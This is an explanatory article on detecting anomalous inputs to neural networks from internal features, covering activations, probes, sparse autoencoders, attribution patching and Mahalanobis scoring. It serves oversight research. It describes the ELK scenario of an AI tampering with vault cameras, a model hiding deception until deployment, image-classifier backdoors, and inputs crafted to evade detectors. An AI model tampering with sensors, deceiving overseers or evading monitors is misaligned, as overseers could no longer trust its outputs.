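# Detecting test inputs that differ from the training distribution with internal model features and anomaly scores

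## Flagging unusual inputs: trusted data, features, scores and thresholds

Anomaly detection with model internals detects inputs to a trained neural network that are unlike those on which people already trust its behaviour. The detector is a separate, usually much simpler program that reads numbers from inside the network as it processes an input. It compares them with those recorded on trusted data and returns an anomaly score, a number that is higher for more unusual inputs. Operators can use the score to discard an output, send it to a human reviewer, or decide which training examples to examine more closely.

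The method combines outlier detection, which has a long history in statistics, with the newer study of what happens inside neural networks, particularly large language models. Outliers are data points that seem to come from a different process than the rest, and machine learning has divided the work of finding them into several related problems. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) puts five of these into one framework. The most relevant here is detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the reference data. It is still unclear how well the combination works. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a wide range of detectors on language models they had trained to go wrong in known ways. Some detectors ranked the anomalies almost perfectly on some tasks,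 but none was effective across all models and tasks.

### From trusted data to a flag

Anomaly detection starts with a trusted set of examples from the training environment, on which the people in charge assume the model's behaviour is normal. These might be conversations that reviewers have judged safe, or questions easy enough for a supervisor to check every answer. If the assumption is wrong and the trusted set contains bad behaviour, the detector will treat that behaviour as normal.

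The next step is to run the model on each trusted example and record features, which are numbers read from inside the model as it runs. A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it using weights fixed during training, and passes on a new list. The numbers an input produces along the way are its activations. The weights are the same for every input, so any trace of how the network handled a particular input will be in its activations.

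Most current language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token a starting vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes how the layers then communicate through a shared channel called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the current vector, computes something, and adds its result back in. The vector after the sixteenth layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the first sixteen layers have added. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a detector can capture much of the model's work so far by recording the vector after a single layer. That vector contains tens of thousands of numbers in large models, and it is only one of several things a detector can record.

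The detector's builder then uses the trusted set to describe the features' normal values. For example, if a single feature averages 10 on the trusted set with a standard deviation of 2, a new input with a feature value of 17 is 3.5 standard deviations from the average, and 3.5 can serve as its anomaly score. If the operator has set a threshold of 3, the detector flags the input.

Real detectors do the same with thousands of features at once. One method in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) fits a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, to a model's final-layer activations on safe conversations. It then scores each new conversation by Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the trusted mean in units of the trusted data's spread in each direction. Other scoring rules describe normal data differently but follow the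 same steps.

The builder uses no labelled anomalies at any stage. If labels were available, the problem would become ordinary supervised learning, as Erik Jenner (2024) points out in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. Instead, the builder has to describe normal inputs well enough that anomalies nobody has described fall outside that description.

### How to tell whether a detector works

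Researchers evaluate a detector on a test set of new normal and anomalous examples, using labels that the detector is not given. They usually measure its performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input.

If three anomalies have scores of 9, 6 and 4, and four normal inputs have scores of 7, 3, 2 and 1, there are twelve pairs of one anomaly and one normal input. The anomaly at 9 scores higher than all four normal inputs, and the anomalies at 6 and 4 each score higher than all but the one at 7. The detector therefore ranks 10 of the 12 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives about 0.5. A result well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score anomalies as less unusual than normal inputs, which sometimes happens.

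AUROC measures only how well the scores rank inputs, but an operator also has to choose a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags by mistake. With a threshold of 5, the detector in the example catches two of three anomalies (67%) and wrongly flags one of four normal inputs (25%). Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches all three anomalies without adding false alarms, because the 7 is still the only normal input above the threshold. Raising it to 8 removes the false alarm but catches only one anomaly. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the AUROC is the area under it. When anomalies are rare, a detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be workable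 on live traffic.

### Three reasons for a high score

A high score means that an input's features lie far from those of the trusted data. This can happen for at least three different reasons, and an operator will usually want to respond differently to each.

A test input may belong to none of the classes the model was trained on. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of animals has no correct label for a chest X-ray. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* calls this appearance of new classes semantic shift, and the model should not make a prediction on such inputs. The survey contrasts it with covariate shift, where the inputs change (to a different drawing style or domain, for example) but the classes may stay the same.

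An input may also look ordinary while the model processes it in an unusual way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that answers "airplane". It may answer this either because the picture has the features of an airplane or because someone has planted a backdoor, a behaviour trained into the model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, here a small checkerboard pattern. If the picture does show an airplane, the answer is correct in both cases, so checking it would not reveal the backdoor.

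The remaining possibility is a harmless shift, where the test inputs differ from the trusted ones but the model handles them by its usual means and no warning is needed. Harder questions are the standard example. EleutherAI's *mad research update* (2024) describes a language model fine-tuned to answer correctly when a prompt named one group of characters and by a faulty rule when it named another. The trusted set held only easy questions and the test set only hard ones. The researchers plotted the model's layer 16 activations on questions about city populations. The direction of greatest variation separated the faulty-rule answers from the normal ones, and the next direction separated the easy trusted questions from the hard but normal test questions. A detector that measures total distance from the trusted mean counts both differences.

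*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) concluded from image experiments that leading methods rely too heavily on covariate shift, and so easily mistake altered pictures of familiar classes for OOD inputs. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) found a related problem in models that make predictions from tables of data. On four datasets, including hospital readmissions and credit defaults, the shift reduced the model's accuracy by less than the paper's threshold for harm, about 4.8 percentage points. Yet Mahalanobis distance, a nearest-neighbour method and three other standard detectors all separated the shifted data from the original with an AUROC of 0.9 or more. They detected the shift very well but were close to useless as warnings of harm, because the shift did so little.

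Researchers also disagree about which shifts count as harmless. Some hold that a good model should cope with every covariate shift, so a detector should react only to new classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues instead that changes in appearance range from mild corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that predictions should be discarded in the most extreme cases. That seems correct, but it means that what counts as an anomaly depends on the task, so someone has to decide which shifts matter before an AUROC can be interpreted.

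### The diamond and the cameras

Much of the interest in unusual processing, rather than unusual inputs, comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It searches through possible action sequences, uses a trained predictor to work out what the vault's camera would show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted picture looks good to humans. Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Some tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake, and their predicted pictures look just as good as those from sequences that keep the diamond safe.

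More cameras might help for a while, but a sufficiently capable system could find plans that fool those too. Another approach starts from the fact that the predictor correctly predicted the tampered picture, so some part of its computation must have taken the tampering into account. The difficulty is extracting that information.

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes joint work with Mark Xu, Paul Christiano proposed a way to check whether a diamond shown on camera is really in the vault without asking the model. Researchers would first collect situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. They would then find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, of why the model predicts a steady image of a diamond in those situations. When the model predicts a diamond on camera in a new situation,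 they would check whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video, no pixel changes, but the usual explanation, that light keeps reflecting off one stable object, no longer holds.

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags predictions that rest on something other than the normal reason, so that the system can avoid the plans behind them. The detector does not have to recognise theft or describe what happened in words a person could follow. Ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs, but Christiano notes that a model might behave anomalously on an innocuous input, or quite normally on an outlier. He hoped that mechanistic anomaly detection would also catch a model that gives honest answers in training only because honesty serves some other goal, and that starts to deceive once deployed.

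The proposal depends on a notion of "explanation" that nobody has yet made work for large networks. Jenner notes that "anomalous mechanism" has no generally accepted formal definition, and that finding one may be the biggest part of the problem. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says he expects finding explanations to be the main bottleneck, and gives it a less than 50% chance of being tractable for neural networks.

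The detectors that researchers can build today therefore rely on statistics instead of explanations. They depend on a hypothesis stated by Johnston and colleagues, that anomalous examples will produce network behaviour that is a statistical outlier relative to normal behaviour. This hypothesis can fail because a strange mechanism may produce ordinary-looking features, or a sound mechanism may produce strange ones. Keenan and colleagues point to earlier work in which attackers crafted inputs to cause the first kind of failure.

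Christiano saw that the second failure would threaten even a detector with proper explanations. Suppose the trusted data contains no attempted robberies, and then a thief arrives and the AI stops him with a new defence. The diamond is safe for a new reason, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. One possible remedy uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence succeeds, the camera and the plate both read normally because the diamond is still there. When a robber tampers with both, the readings no longer share that cause. In 2022 this was a sketch that Christiano and Xu had mostly set aside until they had a better account of explanations. For some purposes, false alarms of this sort are tolerable because the operator can look more closely at whatever is new.

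### Detecting one at a time or in batches

The difficulty of the statistical task depends on when the detector must give its answer. An online detector learns from trusted data alone and must judge each new input as it arrives. An offline detector also has the whole test set as a batch. It can distinguish trusted examples from test examples, but the test examples are not labelled as normal or anomalous. The older literature on outliers similarly distinguishes inductive from transductive methods. Johnston and colleagues link the online setting to high-stakes uses, where even the first bad action must be prevented, and the offline setting to gradual improvement, where an operator collects failures and makes them rarer over time.

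The batch helps when many anomalies share a cause. Suppose there are 1,000 independent Gaussian features, each with a standard deviation of 1 on normal inputs, and anomalies differ only by an extra 3 units along one common direction. An online detector that measures total distance from the trusted mean has an AUROC of about 0.56, because ordinary variation in the other 999 directions obscures the shift. Scoring inputs along the shifted direction alone would raise the AUROC to 0.98. No single input is enough to identify that direction, but a batch with several hundred anomalies may be, since they are all shifted the same way.

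EleutherAI expected this kind of advantage in its own experiments, where every anomalous answer came from a single faulty way of answering. The advantage could disappear if a system had more ways of going wrong than the batch had examples of it going wrong, because each anomaly might then be the only one of its type. An offline detector may also pick up on difficulty instead of anomalies if every question in the test set is harder than the trusted ones.

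## The internal features a detector can read

Online and offline detectors both start from the numbers a model computes as it processes an input, but there are far too many to use them all. Mistral 7B, one of the two open language models that Johnston and colleagues tested, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. A 500-token prompt therefore produces about 65 million residual-stream values, not counting those computed inside the layers. The detector's builder has to select a small part of these values or compute a smaller set of features from them, and no scoring rule can detect an anomaly that the chosen features leave out.

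### Activations

The simplest feature is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token. Reading it adds almost no overhead, because the model computes it anyway and the detector only has to save a copy.

A builder can also record what a single part of a layer adds to the residual stream. Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Johnston and colleagues tried MLP outputs as well as the residual stream. An anomaly confined to one component can be easier to detect in that component's output. If the residual vector has length 100 and an MLP normally adds a vector of length 5, doubling the length of the added vector barely changes the stream but is obvious in the MLP's output. But the residual stream includes contributions from every earlier layer, so it is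 the safer choice when nobody knows where an anomaly will arise.

Detectors usually read the activation vector at the last token of the prompt. The model predicts its answer from this vector, so whatever determines the answer must have reached that position by the final layer. A detector can instead read the vector at a possible answer appended to the prompt. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) did this for some of their probes (small classifiers trained on activations). They appended the true answer to one copy of a question and the false answer to another, then recorded the activations at the answer token in both. This shows how the model represents each answer, but the model has to process two versions of every question.

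Choosing a layer is harder, because finding the one that best separates normal inputs from anomalies would require labelled anomalies. Mallen and colleagues proposed a rule that needs only trusted examples. They trained a probe at every layer to distinguish true from false answers and measured its AUROC on held-out examples of the same kind. The rule selects the earliest layer whose AUROC is at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the cut-off is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.4, or 0.88. If layers 14 to 30 reach 0.88, the rule selects layer 14.

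They preferred early layers because probes on middle layers generalized better to new kinds of question than probes on late layers, although the first few layers held little signal of any sort. EleutherAI saw a similar lack of useful signal at layer 1 in its plots for the city-population questions, where the points formed tight clusters that did not match any distinction the researchers cared about, such as true versus false or normal versus anomalous. The rule finds layers where the correct answer is easy to read, but an anomaly might be clearest in other layers.

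All these choices assume that anomalies leave a statistical trace in the activations. Keenan and colleagues avoid this assumption by slightly changing the model's weights and comparing the effect on the loss for trusted and new inputs.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and flows

Raw activations mix information about the answer with information about topic, wording and much else. The detector's builder can try to transform them so that anomalies are easier to detect.

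A probe extracts from a model's activations only the information relevant to one question. Mallen and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer, using easy questions that the model answered correctly, to predict whether the answer was true or false. Each probe returns log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "true" to the probability of "false". A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, and 0.9 gives about 2.2. Combining the outputs from all the layers reduces Mistral 7B's activations to 32 numbers, one per layer, which show how the answer develops through the network.

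Suppose the model computes the right answer in its middle layers and then switches to a wrong one, with log-odds of, say, +2 at layer 16 and −2 at layer 30. Neither value is unusual alone, but the combination is, because the two layers nearly always agree on trusted questions. There is some reason to expect such patterns, since Mallen and colleagues found that middle-layer probes usually tracked the correct answer even when the model had learned to output a wrong one.

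The training data doesn't settle what a probe has learned. When every trusted answer is correct, "what is true" and "what the model will say" give the same labels, so a probe could learn either. This is a problem when using the probe to find the truth, but less of a problem for anomaly detection, which can benefit if probes at different layers learn different things and then disagree. Probes take little compute to train and run, but they discard anything unrelated to the answer, and it is less clear what they should predict when the model writes an essay instead of "true" or "false".

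A sparse autoencoder (SAE) keeps more of the activation, and its encoder turns it into a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature in a learned dictionary. In the top-k version that Johnston and colleagues used, the encoder keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then approximates the original activation by multiplying each remaining feature's direction by its number and adding the results. The sum might be 3.1 times the direction for feature 812 plus 1.4 times the direction for feature 20,077, and so on through k terms.

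Ideally, each SAE feature corresponds to one concept, so an unusual way of answering activates features that the trusted inputs did not. EleutherAI also noted that this could fail if a model trained to answer by two rules computes both answers on every prompt and chooses between them at the end. The same features might then be active whichever rule the model follows, and only their effects on the output would differ. Even so, SAE features could make an alarm easier to investigate. Jenner notes that many detectors can identify which direction in the activations was unusual, and a person is more likely to understand an SAE direction than an arbitrary one.

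Training an SAE takes a very large number of activations, so researchers tend to reuse existing SAEs. EleutherAI, for example, applied SAEs trained on layers 23 and 29 of the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to fine-tuned copies of the model. However, a reused SAE may lack a feature for something the model learned during fine-tuning, and the detector cannot use information that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

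A normalizing flow is an invertible map, so the original activation can always be recovered from the transformed one. Training adjusts the map until the transformed activations follow a simple distribution. In EleutherAI's experiments, this distribution had independent coordinates, each following a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The map captures the complicated structure of the data, so a simple formula can describe the transformed activations.

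A flow could help when normal activations do not form a single cluster. Suppose one feature is always near −3 or +3 on trusted data and never near 0. A Gaussian fitted to these values is centred on 0, so it treats 0 as the most normal value. A good flow would map the values to a simple distribution by stretching the two clusters and squeezing the gap between them into almost nothing. The value 0 still lands in the middle of that distribution, so the detector must account for the squeezing, which gives 0 a low probability. Most of the work is again in training, and EleutherAI again reused flows trained on the base model, which may not fit activations from a fine-tuned model.

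### Attribution patching

Every feature so far describes the contents of the activations, whereas attribution patching estimates how activations affect the model's output. This method approximates a slower experiment called activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one activation, runs the rest of the model, and measures how the output changes.

The experiment needs a single number to represent the output. Johnston and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, so they used the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit. A logit is the score a language model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. A positive difference means the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No", and the ratio between the two probabilities increases with the difference.

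One way to replace an activation is mean ablation, which substitutes the activation's average over a set of reference inputs. Replacing an attention head's output this way removes whatever is specific to the current input and leaves only its average.

Mistral 7B has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers, so testing them one at a time would take 1,024 extra runs for every input. The shortcut, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, is to treat the rest of the network as if it responded in a straight line. A backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients in training, finds how quickly the output measure changes as each activation changes. The estimated effect of a replacement is then

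effect ≈ (replacement activation − actual activation) · gradient

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results.

For example, a head's output might be (2, 1) on the current input, with a mean of (1, 1). The gradient of the output measure, here the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit, is (0.5, −0.2). The mean minus the actual output is (−1, 0). Multiplying by the gradient gives −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 for the first coordinate and 0 × −0.2 = 0 for the second, so the estimated effect is −0.5. If the "Yes" logit was 1.2 above the "No" logit, replacing this head's output with its mean should reduce the gap to about 0.7, which means the head was pushing the model towards "Yes".

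Suppose we add a third coordinate with an actual value of 9, a mean of 1 and a gradient of 0. A detector that reads activations would give this value a high anomaly score. The estimated effect stays at −0.5, because changing the third coordinate doesn't affect the answer.

One backward pass gives the gradient for every head at once. If the means are computed in advance, each new input needs one forward and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice the compute of a forward pass, so the total is roughly three times the compute needed to run the model. Nanda's original method takes its replacements from a second prompt, which adds another forward pass. Even with that extra pass, patching every head at each of 100 token positions in GPT-2 XL would be about 30,000 times faster than doing each replacement separately.

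### How good the estimates are

The straight-line assumption works best for small changes. Nanda found good estimates for the outputs of individual heads and poor ones for whole residual-stream vectors, which is one reason to patch head by head. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found a weaker match for patches to the connections between components. The estimates tended to be about twice as large as the true effects and explained only 27% of the variation in them. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified two kinds of failure that cause the method to miss important components.

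Estimated effects can fail to match true effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two in models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one model, π0.5, the correlation was 0.09 and not statistically significant. For one kind of altered instruction, the method predicted its largest positive effect where the true effect was negative.

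In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to curvature in the network after the patched component. The largest missing term is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the replacement activation minus the actual one and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. In the worked example, δ is (−1, 0). If the second derivative along the first coordinate is 0.4, the missing term is ½ × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, and the corrected effect is −0.3 instead of −0.5.

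Zhang and Wang also proposed a reliability score, the size of the missing term divided by the size of the original estimate. In this example, it is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. In a test on Pythia-410M, a small model, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Computing the correction takes an extra backward pass for each head, so they suggest correcting only flagged heads. In one experiment on GPT-2, this achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28% of the computation.

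How much the correction helps depends on the task. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five most important components, as a share of the range of true effects. On Llama 3.1 8B, applying the correction in five small steps cut this error from 20% to 4% when the model had to work out which of two people a sentence referred to, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall. Another possible repair is to measure a few components exactly, since Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 test. A third repair, relevance patching, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes, keeps the same multiplication but computes the gradient with modified rules.

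An anomaly detector can tolerate some of these errors. If the method always doubles a certain head's effect, it does so on both trusted and test inputs, so the ranking may not suffer. But the missing term grows with the square of the distance from the mean. If the head's output were (3, 1) instead of (2, 1), with the same gradient and curvature, the simple estimate would double from −0.5 to −1.0, while the corrected one would shrink from −0.3 to −0.2. Estimates are therefore likely to be worst on inputs with unusual activations, which the detector is meant to find.

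### Variations on the replacement

Mean ablation gives one effect per attention head, so each layer of Mistral 7B yields a vector of 32 effects. Johnston and colleagues tried several alternatives.

Principal-component ablation moves a head's output to its average position along the top ten principal components, the directions in which a set of activations varies most, and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. Suppose the first principal component in the two-number example is the direction (0.6, 0.8). Moving from (2, 1) to the average position along this direction gives (1.64, 0.52), so the estimated effect is (−0.36 × 0.5) + (−0.48 × −0.2), or about −0.08. Most of the original −0.5 came from a difference in another direction. Using only the top ten components may filter out noise, but it will also miss anomalies in other directions.

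Ablating along a principal component can also produce spurious effects. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed how a direction can combine a part that distinguishes between inputs but has no effect on the model's output with an unrelated part that affects the output but does not distinguish between inputs. Suppose a head's output is (3, 0), its mean is (1, 0), and only the second coordinate affects the model's answer, with a gradient of (0, 1). Mean ablation correctly gives an effect of 0. If the principal component runs along (1, 1), moving to the average position along it changes the head's output to (2, −1). The estimated effect is then −1, because the ablation changed the second coordinate, which was already at its mean.

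Gradient norms don't require a replacement for the head's output. The feature is the length of the gradient at each head, which for (0.5, −0.2) is about 0.54. It measures how sensitive the answer is to that head, regardless of the head's output. If an input made the answer depend on a normally irrelevant head, the gradient norm at that head would be unusually large, but you can't tell from the norm alone whether the head is pushing towards "Yes" or "No".

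Probe shift combines patching with probes. The builder trains a probe at an intermediate layer to predict the model's final answer on trusted data, then estimates how ablating heads in earlier layers would affect the probe. EleutherAI's 2024 update defines the feature as the effect on the model's output minus the effect on the probe's output. If ablating a head changes the output by −0.5 and the probe by −0.4, the probe shift is −0.1. If it changes the output by −0.5 but the probe by +0.3, the shift is −0.8, and the link between the intermediate and final answers differs from the one on trusted data. Johnston and colleagues' later paper instead describes the feature as an estimate of how much the interventions can reduce the probe's accuracy. Under either definition, each probe needs its own backward pass through the layers below it, so using probes at many layers takes a lot of compute.

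It also matters which components a detector reads. EleutherAI examined the connections between components by replacing activations from a prompt naming a character who answers correctly with those from an otherwise identical prompt naming one who follows a faulty rule. On several datasets, a connection between the MLPs in layers 30 and 31 seemed to play a large part in switching between correct answers and the faulty rule. Patching attention heads could not have found this connection. The experiment required known anomalies, so it could not serve as a detector, but it suggests that a detector limited to attention heads may miss the relevant mechanism.

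### Would effects reveal mechanisms better than activations?

The purpose of mechanistic anomaly detection gives a reason to use attribution patching. Christiano, writing for the Alignment Research Center in 2022, wanted to know how much of an output's deviation from its average could be explained by the reasons that normally make it vary. Mean ablation addresses a rough version of this question, one head at a time.

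A model can favour "Yes" by the same amount on two inputs while relying on different heads. On a normal input, removing head A might lower the output measure by 3 while removing head B does nothing. On an anomalous input, the two heads might swap roles. The effects, (−3, 0) and (0, −3), are easy to tell apart even though the outputs are identical. The raw activations must differ too, but that difference may be hard to find among thousands of others that don't affect the answer. Effects should also help in EleutherAI's scenario where the model always computes both answers and then chooses one. EleutherAI therefore called its attribution methods "mechanistic" and detectors that read only activations "non-mechanistic".

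The advantage is probably smaller in practice. The effects are calculated from the model's activations and fixed weights, so they contain no information beyond what is in a complete record of the activations. They only give more weight to what matters for the answer, which has to be expressed as a single number. For a quiz question, the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No" is a natural choice, but there is no obvious equivalent when a model writes a long program. Measuring effects on the next token may miss a mechanism that matters 200 tokens later.

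Ablation can also mislead. Nanda describes backup heads in GPT-2 Small that take over when another head stops working, so removing the head that normally does the job may appear to change little. Replacing an output with its mean can also put the network in a state it never reaches naturally. For example, a head that produces +3 for some questions and −3 for others has a mean of 0, which it may never output. Finally, a new pattern of effects, like the new defence against the diamond thief, is not necessarily bad.

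If the argument is right, effects should rank anomalies better than activations do on the same models and inputs. An early test, EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, reported that none of its attribution methods consistently outperformed detectors that use only activations. The argument may be wrong, or the methods may have estimated the effects poorly. Repeating the comparison with exact activation patching would be slow, but it would help show which explanation is correct. If exact effects did no better, that would be evidence against the argument.

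### Features built around a guess

All the features above are meant to describe normal processing in general. Johnston and colleagues also tried two features based on a guess about what the anomalies will look like.

One detector uses a probe trained to distinguish the model's activations on common misconceptions from its activations on correct statements, both generated automatically. When the model answers a new question, the probe's output is the anomaly score. The idea comes from earlier work that used probes to detect deception, but this probe targets misconceptions because the models being tested had learned faulty rules of thumb and were not trying to deceive anyone. The probe needs labelled statements but no examples of the actual anomaly. It will work only if the model's activations when it follows a faulty rule somewhat resemble its activations on misconceptions. A model that adds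 one to the first digit of every sum, for example, may not represent its answer the way it represents a misconception.

The other feature measures how easily the model changes its answer. The researchers asked a question, added "One answer is no", asked the question again, and recorded how far the model's answer moved. The method came from research on measuring a language model's uncertainty, and is based on the idea that an answer with weak support should be easier to shift. But a model can apply a bad rule with complete confidence, and its answer would then hardly move. Although Johnston and colleagues group this feature with their others, it requires no access to the model's internals, only an extra run for each rephrased prompt.

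### Combining features and layers

Activations and effects may reveal different anomalies, so EleutherAI tried two ways of using both. In merging, the detector joins the features into one list and computes a single anomaly score. In ensembling, it computes a score from each set of features and averages the scores.

Merging can catch unusual combinations. Suppose two features are always both +1 or both −1 on trusted data, and a new input has +1 for one and −1 for the other. Each value is ordinary by itself, so averaging separate scores would miss the anomaly, but a score computed from both features together could detect it. However, the larger set of features can dominate the smaller one. For one layer of Mistral 7B, merging 32 head effects with 4,096 activation values gives a list in which less than 1% of the entries are head effects. Ensembling gives both sets equal weight, as long as their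 scores are on similar scales. If one score usually runs from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 1,000, the second almost entirely determines the average.

The same choice arises on a larger scale with multiple layers, whose features can be joined into one list or scored separately. EleutherAI joined the effects from different layers into one list, which for Mistral 7B has 1,024 entries. Doing that with the residual stream would give 131,072 numbers per input. Estimating how each pair varies together would then require more than eight billion values, far too many for a few thousand trusted examples. Scoring each layer separately and then combining the scores is more practical, but averaging them can dilute an anomaly that appears in only one layer. If one layer has a score of 10 and the other 31 have their usual score of 1, the average is only 1.28. Taking the highest score would preserve the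 10, but it would also let one noisy layer raise a false alarm.

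## Scoring rules fitted to trusted data alone

An online detector has to fit its scoring rule, the formula that turns the chosen features into an anomaly score, to the trusted set alone. The rule therefore depends on an assumption about what normal features look like between and beyond the trusted examples, and that assumption largely determines which anomalies the detector will miss.

### The Mahalanobis distance

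The most common assumption is that the features of normal inputs follow a Gaussian. The builder estimates its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ from the trusted set. The mean is the average feature vector. Each entry of Σ is the average product of two features' deviations from their means. The diagonal entries are the variances of single features, and the other entries show which features tend to rise and fall together.

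The fitted Gaussian gives every feature vector x a probability density. With d features, its logarithm is

log p(x) = −½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − ½ log det Σ − (d/2) log 2π

Unusual inputs have a low density, so −log p(x) could serve as the anomaly score. The last two terms are the same for every input, so they cannot change the ranking, and neither can the factor of ½. Dropping all three leaves the squared Mahalanobis distance:

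D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The effect of Σ⁻¹ is easier to see with the formula written in terms of principal components, which are uncorrelated on the trusted data. If x lies a distance yᵢ from the mean along component i, and the trusted data has variance λᵢ in that direction, then D² is the sum of yᵢ²/λᵢ over all components. A deviation of a given size therefore adds more to D² in directions where the trusted data varies less.

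Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. Their squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is D² = (x₁² + x₂² − 1.8x₁x₂)/0.19. At the point (2, 2) this is 0.8/0.19 = 4.21, so the distance is 2.05. At (1, −1) it is 3.8/0.19 = 20, so the distance is 4.47. The second point is closer to the mean in a straight line, and neither of its values is unusual alone, but one feature is a standard deviation above its mean while the other is a standard deviation below, which almost never happens on trusted data.

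A single Gaussian assumes one cloud of points, densest at its centre, so it misses anomalies in a gap between clusters. Real features often don't have this shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports that an image classifier's features failed a normality test run on one class at a time. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) connects the Gaussian method's uneven results across image models to feature vectors whose lengths vary too much for a Gaussian. The detector can still work when its densities are badly wrong, because it only has to rank anomalies above normal inputs.

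### Leaving out correlations or directions

The diagonal Mahalanobis distance sets every covariance between different features to zero. It divides each feature's deviation by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. In the example, this gives 2.83 for (2, 2) and 1.41 for (1, −1), which reverses the ranking. Because the rule treats features as independent, it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values.

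A diagonal covariance matrix requires far fewer estimates than a full one. For 4,096 features, the full matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, while the diagonal has 4,096. Johnston and colleagues used the diagonal form for SAE features, which are even more numerous.

Another way to simplify the distance is to sum the contributions from only the top principal components. In the example, the top component runs along (1, 1) with a variance of 1.9, and the other runs along (1, −1) with a variance of 0.1. If the detector keeps only the top one, (2, 2) still has a distance of 2.05, but the distance of (1, −1) falls from 4.47 to 0. This rule assumes that anomalies show up in the directions where normal inputs vary most.

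*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) gives good evidence against that assumption. Its experiment used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with photographs of house numbers as anomalies. The top nine components held about 70% of the variance, and a distance computed from them had an AUROC of 0.88. The other 503 components gave 0.94, as good as all 512 together. Those 503 could tell the ten classes apart with only 20.5% accuracy, compared with 94.1% for the top nine, so most of the signal for detecting anomalies was in directions that the classifier hardly used.

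EleutherAI found a similar drop on its fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B, from an average AUROC of 0.871 with the full distance to 0.796 with the top-component version.

### A separate mean for each class

If the trusted examples have class labels, the builder can give each class its own mean. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced this version for neural classifiers. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance from the input to the nearest class mean. All classes share one covariance matrix, which the builder estimates from each example's deviation from its own class mean.

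Fitting a separate mean and standard deviation to each class gives inputs in the gap between clusters a high anomaly score, provided the labels match the clusters. Suppose one class has a mean of −3 and another has a mean of +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. An input at 0 is then six standard deviations from both means.

Lee and colleagues justified the shared covariance by the form of a classifier's last layer, which computes a score for each class that is linear in the features, then converts the scores to probabilities. If the features of each class followed a Gaussian with a shared covariance, Bayes' rule would give probabilities of this form, because the quadratic term xᵀΣ⁻¹x is the same for every class and cancels. They concluded that the features of a trained classifier might follow such Gaussians. But many other distributions lead to the same class probabilities, so the form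 of the last layer doesn't show that the features are Gaussian.

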